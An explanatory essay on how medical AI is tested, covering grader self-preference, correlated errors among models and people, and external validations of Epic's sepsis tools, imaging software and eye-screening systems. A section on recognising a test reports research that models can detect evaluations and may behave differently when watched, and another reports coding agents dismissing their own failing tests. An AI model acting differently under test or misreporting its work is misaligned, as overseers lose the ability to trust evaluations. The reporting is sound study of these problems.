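The researchers had set a limit of 5% in advance, and the tool failed to meet it. It would have passed if they had counted only the unanimous cases. Leaving out ambiguous patients would make the test unrealistic, but treating a 3–2 vote as the truth also seems wrong. *AcuityBench* (2026) therefore separates the cases on which physicians agree from the ambiguous ones, where it examines how well a model's uncertainty reflects the physicians' uncertainty. Software can do the calculation either way, but people have to choose the approach because the choice depends on how much risk patients should bear.

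Human reviewers may also defer to an answer they have already seen. In the Verily study, doctors first listed possible conditions before seeing the tool's list. The tool's five suggestions included at least one of a doctor's conditions in 76% of comparisons. When doctors saw the tool's list, a majority found at least one suitable condition on it in 376 of 377 cases. Deference may not explain the whole gap, because the first comparison relied on matching text and a doctor may sensibly accept a condition they had not thought of. Patwardhan and colleagues still treated the second result only as supporting evidence.

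Hisada and colleagues found that five criteria still contained foreign assumptions after a specialist had checked them against the AI draft. Each included a Japanese term that made it look properly adapted, such as the name of an institution that did not offer the service in question. Two other doctors caught the mistakes when they reviewed the criteria without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. Five errors in about a thousand criteria is a good record, but catching them depended on this second review. American law on decision-support software has no such safeguard, since the doctor who is supposed to review a recommendation sees it before forming an independent judgment.

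Experts can check an automated grader without marking every answer. If a grader agrees with doctors about 85% of the time, a random sample of roughly 550 verdicts would measure that agreement to within 3 percentage points. At half a minute each, a doctor could mark the sample in under five hours, compared with 400 hours for all of HealthBench. Several doctors should mark the sample separately, before they see the grader's verdicts, and repeat the check whenever the grader or the type of patient changes.

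## Why a model can miss its own faults

A model that checks its own work is likely to miss some of its faults, because the check relies on the same training and often the same misunderstanding that caused them. Most experiments on this use computer programs, since researchers can run a test on a faulty program and a correct one and see whether only the faulty one fails. The exact numbers may not apply to medicine and driving, but the reasons models miss faults probably do.

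### Tests that repeat the mistake

Sepsis can push a patient's temperature too high or too low. Suppose a developer asks a model for code that raises an alarm above 38°C or below 36°C, and the model mistakenly leaves out the lower limit. When the developer then asks for tests, the model may write one that passes only if no alarm sounds at 35°C. The code passes, and the test makes the missing alarm look intentional.

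Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured how much this weakens the tests:

1. Five language models each wrote ten solutions to programming tasks from three standard collections.
2. For each task, the researchers kept one faulty solution that still passed at least half of the reference tests. If there were several, they took the one with the best-hidden fault.
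3. The same model then wrote tests. It did so either in the conversation that contained the faulty code or in a new one that contained only the task description.
4. A test caught the fault if it failed on the faulty program and passed on a correct one.

Tests written after the code caught about 14% of the faults, while tests based on the description alone caught 25%. Giving the model the description alongside the code, or asking it to reason step by step, barely helped. The models seem to have relied on the code to determine what the program should do. But tests based on the description alone still missed three-quarters of these rather difficult faults, so writing the tests in the same conversation as the code explains only part of the problem.

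AI-written tests often trigger a fault without flagging it. Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026) collected 6,066 hard-to-find faults in AI-written programs for *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*. AI-written tests triggered a wrong output for about a third of the faults, but recognised the output as wrong for only 1–2%.

A more capable model may not solve this. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, had 11 models write tests for real faulty code from Java projects, and then for the corrected versions. With the faulty code, 3.84% of the tests treated the fault as correct and 2.98% caught it. With the corrected code, 0.46% treated the fault as correct and 8.51% would have caught it. The models that wrote the most useful tests from correct code also tended to write the most misleading ones from faulty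 code, perhaps because they follow the code more closely.

Bad tests can also make later repairs harder. Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, planted faults in 145 past changes to three widely used software projects and had a model write tests for each. Between 8% and 17% of the tests would fail if somebody fixed the fault, and only 2.4–4.8% revealed it. This is partly because the usual method rewrites a test until it passes on the current code. If a medical device company worked this way, its tests could wrongly flag an update that fixed a fault.

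Sion and April saw no shared misreadings in their experiment, where a strong model worked from precise specifications. The model's programs were correct, but its tests had gaps. For example, it correctly tied a safeguard against double payment to the user rather than the login session, but never tested this. When the researchers planted a fault there, every test still passed.

Other tests are too loose to be of much use. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model that simulated the movement of a solid object and allowed an error larger than the movement itself, so a program that always answered zero would have passed. A test of a sepsis tool that required only 95% accuracy would have the same flaw, since a tool that never raises an alarm can pass it.

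### Graders that favour their own output

A language model that grades answers may prefer its own, a bias known as self-preference. *UDA* (2025), a paper on correcting such biases, compared models' ratings of their own answers with the ratings other models gave. On the ArenaHard set of requests, the difference ranged from −38% to +90%. Some models therefore rated their own answers lower than other models did, so a tester cannot correct for self-preference by subtracting the same amount from every score.

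A model may also rate its own answer highly because the answer is better, as *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) points out. Comparing its rating with those of other models helps to separate bias from real quality, but the other models have biases too. Many graders favour longer answers, and some change their choice when the answers appear in reverse order.

*UDA* cites evidence that hiding which model wrote each answer does not stop large models from favouring their own answers, and that they do so less when the real names are shown. Models may favour their own answers because the style is familiar.

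OpenAI's HealthBench used an OpenAI model as its grader, so self-preference could inflate the scores of OpenAI's products relative to rivals'. The grader's agreement with doctors does not rule this out, because its remaining errors could still favor OpenAI's models. The specific criteria probably limit the effect, since there is less room for bias in judging whether an answer mentions an ambulance than in judging whether it is good overall.

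### Correcting errors without feedback

A model gets new information about its answer from outside feedback, such as a laboratory result or a colleague's objection, but not from rereading the answer. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) cites research from 2023 in which models often failed to improve their reasoning without such feedback, and argues that the benefit of self-correction depends on the task.

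*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) compared how models handled errors in their own output and errors from an outside source. Most corrected the outside errors more reliably. They also responded to outside errors with more words that signal a correction, 179.5% more on one set of maths problems and 73.6% more on another. The models could therefore spot many of the errors they left uncorrected in their own work.

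Part of this comparison is less informative than it looks, because the benchmark's real model errors included only those the models had left uncorrected. Their score for correcting their own errors was therefore zero by design.

In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025), Wu, Kapur and colleagues tried to teach models to correct their own mistakes by planting errors in chains of reasoning and training the models to fix them. This helped little, and models often repeated an error even after detecting it. Wu and colleagues think reinforcement learning works better because the model trains on its own errors. Developers now use reinforcement learning widely, so current models probably correct themselves more often than those of 2023.

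But coding agents still had trouble noticing their own errors in late 2026. *FeatureArc* (2026) describes agents that built software in stages, with hidden tests at each stage. When an agent's own tests passed, its work passed the hidden tests 52.7% of the time. After a failed stage, this fell to 24.5%, and agents rarely noticed their earlier errors. They also tended to dismiss their own failing tests. On tasks where some attempts passed the agent's own tests and others failed, those tests were little better than chance at predicting the hidden results. Of the attempts that passed the agent's tests, 52.9% also passed the hidden tests, compared with 47.9% of those that failed.

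### Recognising a test

Some people drive more carefully with an examiner in the car, and a language model may also behave differently in a test. To do so, it has to detect some difference between tests and ordinary use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) looked for signs of this in six models by training a simple classifier on each model's internal activity to separate test prompts from ordinary ones. In every model, the classifier's AUC at the best layer was above 0.7, clearly better than guessing.

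A difference inside a model does not prove that the model acts on it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which models sometimes said they were being tested, but this had little effect on their behaviour. It also cites an outside evaluator who declined to assess whether a model's behaviour matched its developer's intentions, because the model appeared to recognise that it was being evaluated.

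A test can make a model's behavior look better or worse than it would be in real use. According to *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a model may behave well because it is in a test, or badly because it detects that actions in a simulation have no consequences.

The concern that a model may behave differently when it recognizes a test applies mainly to general-purpose language models, such as those behind health chatbots. A program that sees only a scan has far fewer clues that it is being tested, although engineers can build test detection into ordinary software, as Volkswagen did with its emissions controls. Using human testers does not remove the problem, because a doctor's neatly written case may look just as much like an exam. Checking a sample of real conversations would avoid it, provided patients agree and someone finds out what happened to them.

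### The arithmetic of shared errors

Suppose one AI system looks for tumours on scans, another checks it, and each misses 10% of them. If their misses are independent, both miss 1% of the tumours (0.1 × 0.1). If they tend to miss the same ones, the share is higher:

share that both miss = p₁ × p₂ + φ × √(p₁ × (1 − p₁) × p₂ × (1 − p₂))

Here p₁ is the share of tumours that the system misses, p₂ is the share that the checker misses, and φ (phi) is the correlation between their misses. The correlation is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if both miss exactly the same tumours. If each misses 10% of tumours and the correlation is 0.5, the share that both miss is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.055, or 5.5%.

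| Correlation (φ) | Tumours that both miss | Share of the system's misses that the checker catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 72% |
| 0.39 | 4.5% | 55% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 45% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% |

The last column matters most to a hospital. At a correlation of 0.5, a checker that finds 90% of tumours catches fewer than half of those that the system misses. A seller who reports the checker's results on all tumours would hide this, because the system has already found most of them.

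### Does a second model help?

A second model usually helps, but much less than it would if its errors were independent of the first model's. Engineers ran into the same problem decades ago, when they tried to make software safer by having separate teams write the same program and taking a majority vote of the programs' outputs.

In 1986, Knight and Leveson reported a test of this idea in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification without discussing the work. Each program used radar data to determine whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each passed 200 trial cases before the researchers ran all 27 on a million more.

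Six of the programs never failed, and the rest were right more than 99% of the time. But two or more failed together on 1,255 cases. Based on their individual failure rates, this would have happened on about 126 cases if the programs had failed independently. On two cases, eight programs failed at once. Students at both universities had made some of the same subtle mistakes in geometry and arithmetic, even though they had worked separately.

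Some supporters of the method attacked the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of misdescribing it. In the original paper, they had studied one small program and concluded only that voting may give less protection than the theory predicts. Butler and Finelli went further in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* and argued that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the reliability that life-critical software needs.

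*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million cases, against about 115 expected. That is fewer than among the students, but each case counts once whether two programs fail on it or twenty. Twenty-one programs failed at least once, and in 121 of their 210 possible pairs, both programs failed on exactly the same cases. Many made the same mistake when finding the smallest circle around three points. They drew the circle that passes through all three, which can be too big.

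Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three, but mostly by outvoting unusually bad programs. The cutoff for the worst 5% fell only from 429 failures for single programs to 419 for groups, because a majority vote cannot remove an error that most programs in the group share.

Language models also share errors when they grade. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.39 between the errors of nine AI judges. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

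effective judges = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

With k = 9 judges and an error correlation of φ = 0.391, the panel is equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. Some of those items may have had a wrong answer key, but probably not enough to explain the gap.

A majority vote among models can be less accurate than the best model in the group. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Fifteen models voting together were right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, including many that the vote got wrong.

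Choosing models from different developers reduces shared errors somewhat. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors overlap more between models from the same developer and between more accurate models. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues had 12 models solve 224 programming problems and let groups of the resulting programs vote. The groups achieved less than half the improvement that independent errors would have allowed, and less than 30% when all the programs came from a single model.

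A different model also has to be good at finding faults. In Sion and April's experiment, a fresh copy of the builder's model caught 95% of the planted faults, while a model from another company caught 85%, as did the builder's own tests. In the formula, a lower φ may not make up for a higher p₂.

### Human testers share errors too

Knight and Leveson's programmers were people, and their errors still overlapped, so replacing a model with a person does not guarantee different errors. Doctors and AI systems can also find the same cases difficult. In *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026), five AI systems diagnosed 150 primary care cases, and all five put a wrong diagnosis first in eight of them. Every physician who answered also put a wrong diagnosis first in seven of those eight, so asking these physicians could have corrected at most one case.

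People who check each other also gain less than they would if their errors were independent. *Tool and Trainer?* (2025) describes an experiment on cancer diagnosis in which people working without AI were right 67.8% of the time. A majority vote raised this to 70.5%, but it would have raised it to 75.6% if their errors had been independent.

The case for human testers therefore depends on whether their errors differ from the model's. There is some evidence that they do. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* analysed more than 2,000 written medical cases and found that groups of physicians and models together did better than groups of either alone. Hamidi and colleagues likewise suggest that AI-written code contains different kinds of mistake from human code. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors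 of three language models, compared with a typical 0.1–0.3 between people. (The human range comes from earlier research, so the comparison is rough.)

A human checker can be useful even if they are less accurate than the system. If the system misses 10% of tumours and a doctor misses 30%, together they miss only 3% when their errors are independent. If the checker instead misses 10% but their errors have a correlation of 0.5 with the system's, together they miss 5.5%. The doctor loses this advantage if the correlation between their errors and the system's rises above about 0.18. Hospitals therefore have a good reason to let the doctor read the scan before seeing the system's answer.

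### What a tester needs

The experiments suggest that a tester should make different errors from the system, have different interests from its developer, and be able to find out what happened to the patient or the car. Being human helps with each of these but does not guarantee any of them.

People are useful testers because their errors differ from the model's. A capable model from another developer also helps, though to a lesser extent, and even the same model does better if it starts afresh. Testers also do better when they are told what the system is supposed to do. *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (2026) reports that AI testers with a list of the intended rules caught more faults and raised fewer false alarms, since they no longer had to guess the right answer. For a medical product, doctors would have to write or at least approve that list.

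The interests a test serves depend on who controls it, whether a person or a model does the grading. A grading model earns nothing from a sale, but the company using it can choose the grader, rewrite its instructions and publish only the best result. People outside the company therefore have to control those choices.

Access to real outcomes is the most valuable of the three, because it can expose an error that everybody shares. If five models and a radiologist all call a lump harmless, a biopsy can still show that it is cancer. Software can compare thousands of predictions with outcomes once these are recorded, but people have to take the biopsies, follow up the patients who went home and investigate the crashes.

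Outcomes also need interpretation. If the sepsis tool raises an early alarm and antibiotics stop the infection, the patient's record may not show sepsis, and a tester who counts only confirmed cases would score a correct alarm as false. Someone who understands the treatment has to design the comparison, for example by running the tool silently for a few weeks so that its alarms cannot affect care.

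## How medical AI performs when outsiders test it

Outsiders who test medical AI often get worse results than the developer published. This does not by itself show that the developer's tests were biased, because a result can drop for three reasons:

- New data: the patients, scanners or record-keeping differ from those the developer used.
- New testers: people with nothing to gain make choices that a developer could have made in its own favour.
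- A stricter outcome: the testers ask more of the system, for example by counting a sepsis alarm only if it sounds before a doctor suspects sepsis.

A drop in measured performance is a direct argument for independent testing only if the new testers caused it. If new data caused the drop, the developer could test at more hospitals. If a change in the outcome being measured caused it, a regulator could tell developers which outcome to use. Most comparisons change two or three of these factors at once, so the few studies that change only one are especially useful.

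### Epic's first sepsis tool

Epic released its first sepsis tool in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals took it up. The company reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. Researchers at the University of Michigan tried the tool on 38,455 stays at their own hospital and measured an AUC of 0.63, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. They set the alarm to sound at a score of 6, which was within Epic's recommended range:

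| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alarm | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The sepsis prediction tool caught 33% of the sepsis cases, and only 12% of its alarms were correct. False alarms also wear staff down. In MedCity News' *Popular sepsis prediction model works ‘substantially worse’ than claimed, researchers find* (2021), a doctor describes a patient with lung disease whose shortness of breath and fast heartbeat set off warnings two or three times a day.

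All three reasons could apply here. The hospital was new to the model, Epic did not run the test, and the researchers used a different outcome. Epic relied on billing codes to decide who had sepsis and treated the moment a clinician intervened as the start of the illness. The Michigan team used clinical criteria closer to official ones and left out scores from after a clinician had intervened. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition wasn't the one that mattered to patients.

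Epic disputed the study on other grounds, saying that the researchers had picked a low alarm threshold, suited to a rapid response team that wants to check many patients (Jercich, *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*). But AUC does not depend on the threshold, so Epic's objection cannot explain the drop to 0.63. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but the tool would probably have caught even fewer than a third of the cases.

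Epic also said that hospitals need to tune the tool before they use it. That is a better objection if tuning means refitting the model to local patients, but the company's statement was mostly about thresholds. Epic added that the tool would probably have identified 183 patients whom doctors might otherwise have missed. The researchers had used the same number to criticize the tool, because it is only 7% of the patients with sepsis. Staff would have had to check about 38 patients with alarms for each of the 183 they found.

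MedCity News reports that Epic also cited a Colorado preprint in which the tool was more accurate than the early warning score hospitals there were using. Both findings can be true, because a tool can be more accurate than a weak alternative and still miss most cases.

### Changing one thing at a time

Another Michigan team later changed only the outcome. They took the scores that Epic's tool had already given to about 77,000 patients and calculated the AUC three times, each time with a different cut-off for which scores to count. The results appear in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024):

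| Scores counted | AUC |
|---|---|
| Throughout the stay | 0.87 |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 |
| Before a doctor ordered a blood culture | 0.53 |

The patients, software and testers were the same each time. Changing the cut-off alone lowered the AUC by 0.25 between the first row and the second, more than the gap between Epic's figures and the 0.63 from the earlier study. The choice of outcome could therefore explain that gap, but this does not prove that it did.

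Jenna Wiens, who led the work, suspects that the tool was relying on signs that doctors already suspected sepsis. Patients who have just had a blood culture or antibiotics are more likely to have sepsis, so a tool that uses this information will look accurate, but its alarm is of little use once doctors suspect the disease. Among patients whom nobody yet suspected of having sepsis, the tool did hardly better than chance.

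The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a third study, in which researchers ran the tool on more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals and used the same method at each. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, by Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), reports that the AUC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 across the hospitals. It was 0.54 and 0.56 at the two hospitals where about 12% of patients had sepsis, and at least 0.60 at the other seven, where sepsis was less common.

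The tool also did worse at hospitals where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once, though these hospitals might have the most use for a warning. Very sick patients often have a fast pulse and abnormal blood tests whether or not they have sepsis, so it is harder to tell which of them have it.

The tool scored below Epic's range at all nine hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that results from other outside tests have ranged from 0.47, which is worse than guessing, to 0.83. The highest of these results matches Epic's best figure.

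None of these studies isolates the effect of new testers, which would require Epic and an outside team to measure the same patients against the same outcome. The episode is strong evidence for validating models externally and choosing the outcome carefully, and weaker evidence that Epic tilted its own results. But outsiders changed the outcome being measured. Epic could have excluded late scores itself but had no commercial reason to.

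### The newer version

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, and this time the outside results agreed with the company's. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 patient encounters at four American health systems. They measured AUCs of 0.82, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.92, and Epic had reported 0.83 to 0.86.

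The old version ran silently on the same patients, so the researchers compared the two versions using the same data, testers and outcome. The new one did better at every site. Its AUC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90, when the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians had ordered antibiotics, cultures or a lactate test. The new version seems to depend less on doctors' suspicions than the old one did.

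Wong also led the 2021 study that criticised the first version, so it is hard to claim that the outside testers always find fault. Epic had also addressed several published criticisms, such as the use of antibiotics as a clue, so outside testing may have helped improve the product. The new version has been slow to spread, though. In August 2025, Epic said that 95 organisations were using it and more than 100 still used the old one.

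The new version has problems that its AUC does not reflect. Wong and colleagues set the threshold at each site so that the tool would catch 60% of sepsis cases, and between 13% and 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. That threshold ranged from 14 at one site to 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many cases or overwhelm its nurses with alerts.

The 60% figure also excludes some patients. Epic advises against using scores from the first hour of care until a blood count is available, so the researchers excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis before then. These patients made up 30% of the sepsis cases at Michigan. If they count as missed, the tool caught about 42% of all sepsis cases there (0.60 × 0.70) and roughly 48% to 54% at the other three sites.

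Each site had also tuned the tool on its own past patients, so the study cannot measure how well it works without this tuning. The tool was already issuing alerts, which may have prompted some of the antibiotic and culture orders that the researchers used to define sepsis. They found no rise in recorded sepsis after the switch, which makes a large effect of this kind less likely.

Sepsis tools do not always perform worse on new data. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, tested the Sepsis Watch tool at four sites in a community health system and measured AUCs of 0.906 to 0.960. Duke University developed the tool and Duke researchers took part in the test, so this was external validation by the developer. The results are not directly comparable with those for Epic's sepsis model because the patients and methods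 differed.

### Epic's other prediction tools

Patel and colleagues gathered 22 outside studies of Epic's tools, covering more than sepsis. The outside figures here are averages across studies, except the figure for deaths in intensive care, which comes from a single study.

| What the tool predicts | AUC reported by Epic | AUC measured by outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Death in intensive care | 0.90 | 0.89 |
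| Deterioration on the ward | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Sepsis (first version) | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 |
| Death in the longer term | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 |

Outside testers got almost the same results as Epic for the top two tools. If self-interest had inflated all of the company's figures, these should have dropped too. They may have matched because whether a patient died or needed intensive care is hard to dispute, whereas there is more room for choice in how to define sepsis.

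Having a clear outcome to predict cannot be the whole explanation, because death and missed appointments are equally clear outcomes and Epic's figures for them held up badly. Two of the three studies behind the longer-term death figure covered only cancer patients and found AUCs of 0.71 and 0.73. Nearly everyone in such a group is at high risk, which makes the patients harder to rank by risk. The remaining study covered more than 200,000 older adults and found an AUC of 0.82, closer to Epic's figure but still below it. Testing on new data probably accounts for much of the difference.

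Results also varied widely around the averages. The AUC for deterioration was 0.85 at one hospital and 0.63 in a group of 500 COVID patients. The sepsis average comes from only three studies, each with at least one researcher from the University of Michigan, so it is less independent than it might seem from the total of 900,000 patients.

### Software that reads scans

Yu, Mohajer and Eng (2022), in *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis*, reviewed 86 imaging algorithms with published results on both data like those used in development and data from elsewhere. Most did worse on the outside data. The review compared datasets, not testers, so it doesn't show whether independent testers get different results.

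The outside datasets were usually smaller, so some of the individual drops may be due to chance. The reviewers could not calculate a meaningful average because the algorithms covered different diseases, body parts and types of scan. Some algorithms did better on outside data, but Yu and colleagues warn that this may mean the new patients were unrepresentative or that some of the outside data had leaked into training. Leakage is a problem in eye screening, where Retina Today cites a meta-analysis in which many algorithms had used the same image collections for training and for supposedly external validation.

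Two other meta-analyses quantify the difference. ReachMD summarises one on software that looks for fractures on CT scans, and the other is *Deep learning in image-based breast and cervical cancer detection*.

| | Sensitivity, internal data | Sensitivity, external data | Specificity, internal data | Specificity, external data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractures | 94% | 85% | 91% | 92% |
| Breast and cervical cancer | 89% | 83% | 83% | 85% |

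A drop in sensitivity from 94% to 85% means that the software misses 15 of every 100 fractures instead of six. Specificity barely changed in either case. Sensitivity may have fallen because scans from a new hospital tend to get lower scores, so a fixed threshold flags fewer of them. If so, a hospital could recover some of the lost sensitivity by lowering the threshold, but it would get more false alarms. The AUC in the cancer studies fell by only 0.03, which suggests that the software still ranked patients almost as well as before.

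These figures are less reliable than Yu's comparison in one respect. The external results came partly from different studies and algorithms, so weaker software might explain some of the gap. Only eight of the cancer studies tested their algorithm on external data.

### Eye screening in Seattle, Atlanta and London

Outsiders have twice compared many commercial products for diabetic eye screening on the same patients. In *Multicenter, Head-to-Head, Real-World Validation Study*, Lee, Yanagihara and colleagues (2021) tested seven systems from five companies on 311,604 images of 23,724 American veterans. The companies supplied the systems on locked workstations without an internet connection. Sensitivity ranged from 51.0% to 85.9% and specificity from 60.4% to 83.7%. Cleland and colleagues point out that these results were worse than the vendors' own.

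All three reasons applied again. The images and the testers were new, and the outcome was strict because the veterans' health system refers patients with any retinopathy, whereas many health systems refer only moderate or worse disease. The mildest cases may show a single tiny bulge in a blood vessel, which people miss too. When experts regraded a sample of the images, the veterans' usual graders had a sensitivity of 82% and a specificity of 84%. One system matched the usual graders on both measures.

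The researchers also included poor-quality photographs. Vendors' studies have often excluded blurred images, although clinics still have to care for those patients. In Seattle, where staff did not routinely widen patients' pupils with drops, 16% of visits produced images too poor to grade. In Atlanta, where staff did so routinely, the figure was 2%.

The definition of disease does not explain every poor result. When the researchers looked only at moderate or worse retinopathy, three systems did about as well as the human graders. But one system missed about a quarter of the patients with the most advanced stage, which can quickly destroy sight. The human graders missed none of them in the gradable images. All seven systems had regulatory approval or were in clinical use somewhere in the world.

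Rudnicka and colleagues later tested eight systems on London patients and named each system in the published results. "Referable" disease here means retinopathy serious enough for the programme to send the patient for further assessment.

| System | Referable disease caught | False alarms among patients without referable disease | False alarms among patients with no visible disease |
|---|---|---|---|
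| NEC | 98.7% | 69.5% | 61.4% |
| EyeArt (Eyenuk) | 98.2% | 39.8% | 26.4% |
| EyeCheckup | 95.8% | 60.1% | 50.6% |
| OphtAI (Evolucare) | 89.8% | 25.5% | 13.2% |
| DRISTi (Artelus) | 87.2% | 44.0% | 38.9% |
| Remidio | 87.0% | 19.1% | 8.6% |
| MONA | 84.2% | 13.5% | 4.3% |
| Retmarker | 83.7% | 24.6% | 18.2% |

Only Remidio's system met both of the programme's standards for human graders, 85% sensitivity and 80% specificity. The researchers still judged several products suitable because they would use the software only to remove low-risk patients from the queue. Human graders would then assess everyone it flagged, so a false alarm would take up a grader's time but not send a healthy patient to hospital.

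A health service still has to choose between very different products. About 12% of the London visits involved referable disease. At that rate, in 100,000 visits, NEC's system would send roughly 73,500 to human graders and miss about 160 referable cases, while MONA's would send about 22,800 and miss about 1,900. Most of the misses would be mild retinopathy with signs of damage near the centre of the retina, and MONA's system still caught 96.8% of cases at the most serious stage. A programme that compared only sensitivity or only labour savings could easily choose the wrong system.

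All eight systems did at least as well on serious disease as the people who grade the images first, and their sensitivity differed little between ethnic groups. A health service can put more weight on these favorable results because the researchers had no commercial interest in any of the products.

The much better results in London than in the American study don't show that the software improved by that much, because London staff routinely widened patients' pupils and the main outcome left out the mildest disease. For mild retinopathy without damage near the centre of the retina, the London systems flagged between 44% and 97% of cases, a spread at least as wide as in the American study, which counted mild disease.

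An older comparison of three systems on 20,258 patients, described in Retina Today, shows why a buyer needs to know both a system's sensitivity and its specificity. One system had a sensitivity of 100% because it flagged every patient as diseased or impossible to grade.

### Who declined to take part

Most vendors stayed out of both studies. Lee and colleagues invited 23 companies and promised to anonymise their results, but only five (22%) completed the study. In London, where companies had to accept publication under their own names, eight of 25 (32%) took part. These figures don't support the fear that naming products will drive vendors away. However, the London vendors may have had more to gain, because a national screening programme is a very large customer.

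Some companies were invited to both the anonymous study and the named one. Airdoc and Retina-AI Health took part only in the anonymous study, while Remidio took part only in the named one. Six companies stayed out of both, including Google and the maker of IDx-DR, the system that the FDA authorised in 2018.

Companies may have declined for reasons other than a weak product. Some products may not have had the right European certificate, and a small firm might not have had engineers to spare. A company with good published results has little to gain from another test and something to lose. But Rudnicka and colleagues acknowledge that some vendors may have declined because they feared poor results, and that those who joined may have developed their software on patients similar to those in the test. The average product on the market could therefore be worse than the eight in the table.

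### Does vendor funding change the results?

The fracture studies come closer to isolating the effect of the testers' interests. In *Artificial intelligence in commercial fracture detection products*, Husarek, Hess and colleagues gathered 17 studies of seven products that look for broken bones on ordinary X-rays. They compared four industry-funded studies with 11 that had no industry funding. The funded studies reported sensitivity 5 percentage points higher and specificity 4 points lower.

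This pattern looks more like the result of a lower alarm threshold than of funding simply inflating the results, which should have raised both figures. About 21% of the X-rays in the review showed a fracture. At that rate, the funded studies' figures would mean about 10 more fractures found and 32 more false alarms per 1,000 X-rays. Not every hospital would welcome that trade, and it hardly suggests better software.

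This is evidence against the idea that vendor funding always makes a product look better, but it is limited. With only four funded studies, one unusual result could move the average a lot, and the two groups of studies may not have covered the same products or bones. Vendors may also block publication of results they dislike, and Husarek and colleagues could include only published studies. Even when a vendor pays, a hospital team that chooses its own patients and publishes whatever it finds is more independent than the vendor's own staff.

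Developers sometimes publish unfavorable results about their own products. Verily's employees, for example, reported that the company's symptom tool had failed the safety limit they had set for it. AuntMinnie's *AI fracture detection tools tested head-to-head* describes a study in which researchers compared three products on 1,037 adults and identified each product and its maker.

Public bodies and charities paid for much of the outside testing described here. The English health service, the Health Foundation and Wellcome funded the London eye study, and American public research grants supported the study on veterans. The Michigan study of the timing of sepsis scores received money from Cisco's research arm, the National Science Foundation and the university. None of these funders sold the products tested.

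### Fewer errors, but no fewer treatment failures

The choice of outcome matters just as much for language models. In 2025, OpenAI and Penda Health, which runs clinics in Kenya, published a study of AI Consult, a tool that checks a clinician's decisions during a visit and warns of possible mistakes. Clinicians who had the tool made fewer clinical errors. The organisations behind the tool helped run the study, so it was developer testing.

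In a 2026 randomised trial, treatment failed in 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had AI help and 2.0% of those whose clinicians did not, so there was no sign of a benefit on that measure.

Both results can be right, because the outcome changed. Most people who visit a primary care clinic get better even if the clinician makes a mistake, and some get worse after perfect care. Suppose that clinical errors cause a quarter of treatment failures and that the AI prevents one error in six. Failures would then fall from 2.0% to about 1.92%. To have an 80% chance of detecting so small a difference, a trial would need more than 400,000 patients in each group:

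patients per group ≈ 7.84 × (p₁ × (1 − p₁) + p₂ × (1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the failure rates without and with the AI.

Other explanations are less favourable. The AI might mainly prevent errors that would have done no harm, such as an incomplete history. It might also lead clinicians to write fuller notes, so that reviewers who judge care from the notes see fewer errors even if the care is the same. Counting errors is still useful, because it can reveal an improvement too small or too slow to show up as treatment failure. But a health ministry deciding whether to pay for such a tool should give more weight to the trial, since patients come to a clinic to get better.

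### The ChatGPT Health triage test

In an outside test of ChatGPT Health, Ramaswamy and colleagues found that the tool underrated the urgency of about half of the emergencies. Their test used different conversations and a different scoring method from OpenAI's own benchmark, so the result cannot show that OpenAI had measured its product unfairly.

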